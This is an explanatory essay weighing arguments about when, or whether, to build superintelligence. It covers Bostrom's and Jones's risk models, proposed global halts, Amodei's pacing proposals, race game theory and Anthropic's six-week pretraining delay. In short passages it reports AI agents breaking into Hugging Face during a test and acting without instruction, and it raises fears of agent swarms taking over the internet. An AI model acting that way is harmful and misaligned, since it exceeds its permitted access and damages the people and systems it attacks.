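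Bostrom also argues that the timing of the delay matters. Researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over until AGI exists, when they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with the research. He assumes that safety would then improve very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for around another year, and then more and more slowly. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it to full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

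The plan to stop and study a working AGI before releasing it relies on someone stopping when the machine is most valuable and rivals are closest. It also assumes that people can study the machine safely, though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Bostrom acknowledges that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom's death rate also makes waiting seem more harmful than it is. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young. For short delays, it is more accurate to use the actual rate of 0.75%, which justifies waiting even when safety improves more slowly than Bostrom's rate would require.

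People's interests also differ. If the risk is again 10%, a healthy 20-year-old thinking only of survival should wait if a year of research cuts it by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should wait only if the research would remove the risk entirely. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would make the best launch date earlier. But a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including the healthy 20-year-old, who could not refuse the risk as a heart patient can refuse an operation.

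In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims are more limited. When he posted the paper online, he stressed that it left out factors that matter in deciding the best date all things considered. The largest of these is the interests of people who have not been born yet.

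### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in the local supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This is a reason to hurry, but extinction would lose far more lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

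If the future could last a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, and a one-year delay loses a billionth of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Waiting to build superintelligence has its own risk, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of extinction from war, disease or another cause that superintelligence would prevent, that risk becomes the largest factor in deciding whether to wait.

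| Whose lives count, with a 10% risk from AI | Smallest cut in the risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.7 points |
| All future generations, with no other dangers | 0.0000001 points |
| All future generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 0.09 points |

Even in the last row, waiting is justified at much slower rates of progress than it would be if only living people counted. But counting future people too doesn't support a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and giving up advanced technology forever might do that.

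The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. The 2026 paper works out that case in detail. Which paper readers find more persuasive depends on whether they think failing to create a happy person is a loss. Philosophers have not settled that question, and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

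### Jones's model of wealth and survival

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year it runs. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the model works.

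To compare money with survival, he uses the value people place on their own lives. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. A 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and they should never start.

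As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption matters less. They should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1% risk then cancels the 10% gain. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, but if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last.

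| Consumption | Wellbeing if γ = 1 | Wellbeing if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 55 times as much | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7.0 |

With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. They should stop sooner in the second case because no amount of wealth could make a person more than a sixth better off, which leaves little reason to risk a life that is already good.

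Poorer people should accept more risk than richer people with the same γ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, and should accept even the 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years' consumption, and should refuse even the 1% risk. In this model, the richest people, including the heads of the AI companies, gain the least from becoming richer.

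Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. He uses it to find how large that risk could be before people should permanently refuse the AI. He also assumes in this model that AI would halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Consumption grows 10% a year | The same, with half the deaths | Unlimited consumption at once | The same, with half the deaths |
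|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ of 2 or 3, unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer life justifies a risk of more than one in four. Survival doesn't lose its value as people get richer, and a lower death rate can directly offset a chance of dying in a catastrophe. In Jones's main case, the value of future life is inversely proportional to the sum of the death rate and a 1% discount for time. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers that sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes future life a third more valuable. People could then accept a 25% chance of losing it and be no worse off, even if they became no richer.

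The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine. If general AI turned out to be excellent at producing goods but no better than existing methods at keeping people alive, anyone with a γ of 2 or more should be very cautious about it.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make people less cautious. With less discounting and γ at 2, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises to 91% if it does. This looks like the opposite of Bostrom's 2003 conclusion because the two assume different choices. Jones's society must use AI now or never, so refusing gives every later generation a shorter life. Bostrom's utilitarian could wait for a safer version and lose hardly any of those generations.

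Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing. A 2025 correction to the extension fixed a coding error that had caused the original results to miss some worthwhile pauses. Jones has since studied how much society should spend on reducing the danger, in a 2025 paper (listed in Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*). Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would set a lower limit on acceptable risk.

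### Halting until safety is shown

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it, and on research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date, but according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Their position follows from their estimate of the danger. If catastrophe is nearly certain, launching superintelligence would not save the people who would die while waiting for it.

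Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at Yudkowsky's institute, describe an agreement that could bring about such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep the safe AI applications they already have. Verification is central because the two countries would not trust each other. The agreement would last only until AI development could continue without the risks of extinction, war and misuse.

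The AI Futures Project recommends a long delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries.

Among people now alive, those ten years of delay would lose more lives than they saved even if they cut a 10% risk to 3%, because ten years of deaths at 0.75% a year come to just over 7% of the population. If they cut the risk from 50% to 10%, they would save far more lives than they lost. A supporter of *AI 2040* therefore needs to believe either that the danger is large or that future generations matter a good deal.

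### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development around that summer and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

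He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same within hours and agreed that frontier development needed pacing, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026).

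Amodei saw little sense in a halt when the pause letter appeared in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought studying them would reveal little about alignment. He thinks current models are far better subjects, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping AI development, calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

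An enforceable agreement with China would largely answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, so the force of that worry depends mainly on whether such an agreement is possible. The expected benefits count against waiting only once safety research has slowed down. If two extra years cut the risk from 10% to 5%, that would be a reduction of 2.5 percentage points a year, more than three times what is required in the timing example. If a third and fourth year reduced the risk by nearly as much, Amodei's argument for pacing would support a longer delay than he wants.

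The November essay proposes American legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block the training or use of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. The delay would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping other uses of the model.

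Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies can restrain themselves at all. He points out that outside monitors influence banks because a government can punish the banks, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The November proposals partly meet the objection about monitors, since they would give the government power to act on what evaluators find.

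### Going ahead quickly

Grech reports that President Trump rejected pacing in September because he thought it would give China an advantage, and that he called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. But his government has not opposed every precaution. Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

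In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, considers the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares "extremely incorrect" and Amodei's call for pacing dubious.

People who want to build AGI can also argue that it could prevent many deaths, which is a good argument if the risk is low. It is a weaker argument for racing other countries, because a country that wanted to save as many lives as possible would be glad if a rival cured cancer first. The case for building AGI before China does therefore has to depend on what the winner would do with its power.

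Bostrom raises the best practical objections to slowing down. A halt might push research towards less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving while the most advanced training stopped, AI could advance suddenly when the halt ended, and people would have no experience with the versions in between. A halt that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to try again. These are reasons to design a halt carefully, and most of them apply less to an agreement that also covers chips, algorithms and military work.

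### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

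By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work overnight.

In a later comment on Anthropic's data about its use of AI, Narayanan argues that handing more tasks to AI does not imply an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He welcomes the slower progress that results because it gives people regular chances to notice and correct mistakes. A fully automatic loop in which AI builds its successors could remove those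 chances, so he would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power or define superintelligence in law.

On this view, AGI has no single launch date, trying to calculate the best one is of little use, and safety comes from ordinary institutions and from keeping people in the process. Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR thinks much of the speedup comes from AI's help. This is some evidence against the view but does not refute it, because people at Anthropic still direct the research. Narayanan wants to regulate the automatic loop, which in practice is close to Amodei's waiting period, though the two disagree about how soon anyone will need such a measure.

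### If others will build it anyway

Many people at AI companies justify their work by saying that if they didn't do it, someone less careful would. A simple game shows when this is a good argument. Suppose two companies can each reach superintelligence, and each must choose whether to race or pace itself. A good outcome is worth 100 points to the company that arrives first and 50 to the other, which shares in the cures but not in the power or profit. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The chance of a good outcome is 95% if both pace themselves, 80% if only one races, and 70% if both race. If only one races, it always arrives first. Otherwise, each is equally likely to arrive first.

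| Average result for the first company | Second company paces | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company paces | 71 | 40 |
| First company races | 80 | 52.5 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 52.5 each, though each would have got 71 if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, and appeals to conscience do little to solve it.

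Greater danger changes the companies' incentives. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60% when one company races and 50% when both do. Racing against a company that paces then yields 60, less than the 71 each gets when both pace, so each company prefers to pace if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing (37.5 against 30). The problem is then mainly a lack of trust, which inspections could solve without either company making a sacrifice. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, winning the race is worth almost nothing, so the expectation that others will build it is no longer a reason to build it first.

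Companies can also change the game through a treaty or a law that punishes racing. A fine worth 15 points would make pacing the better choice in every square of the original table. But someone must be able to detect racing and collect the fine, and no government can yet do this to a company in another powerful country.

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic with a different calculation. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% when another company does, stopping alone is a bad bet. Anthropic has similarly said that a halt by one company would only "change who the front-runner is", according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay.

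That calculation leaves out the effect of an extra competitor. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building AGI first, its taking part raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its entry also makes every company hurry, which lowers each one's chance of a good outcome by seven points, the benefit disappears. Every company can also believe it is the careful one, and at least some of them must be wrong.

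Amodei answers that a careful company prompts the others to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that even the standard Anthropic aims for is far too low, so the result is a faster race to superintelligence with inadequate safety.

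China makes the argument harder to answer, because American law cannot bind Chinese companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, much longer than the American lead. He would therefore halt AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei is more optimistic about what a year or two of work could achieve, and wants to keep the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. They disagree about whether to stop first largely because they disagree about how long alignment will take.

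### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

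Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The delay is a counterexample to the simplest version of the race argument, that no company can slow down alone. It doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company raised $81 billion in its sale of shares.

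However, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and an AI model that starts training in January can use what the company learns in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a sacrifice at all, or whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway.

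Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, may matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if the company kept this up while AI took over its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

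Under the assumptions of the timing example, a three-day delay would need to lower a 10% risk of catastrophe by only about 0.006 percentage points to save more people than would die because of the delay. Six weeks of work by 100 extra people could plausibly do that, since most of the benefit would come from what they learned rather than from the delay itself. But three days would give governments hardly any more time to prepare, and it is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.
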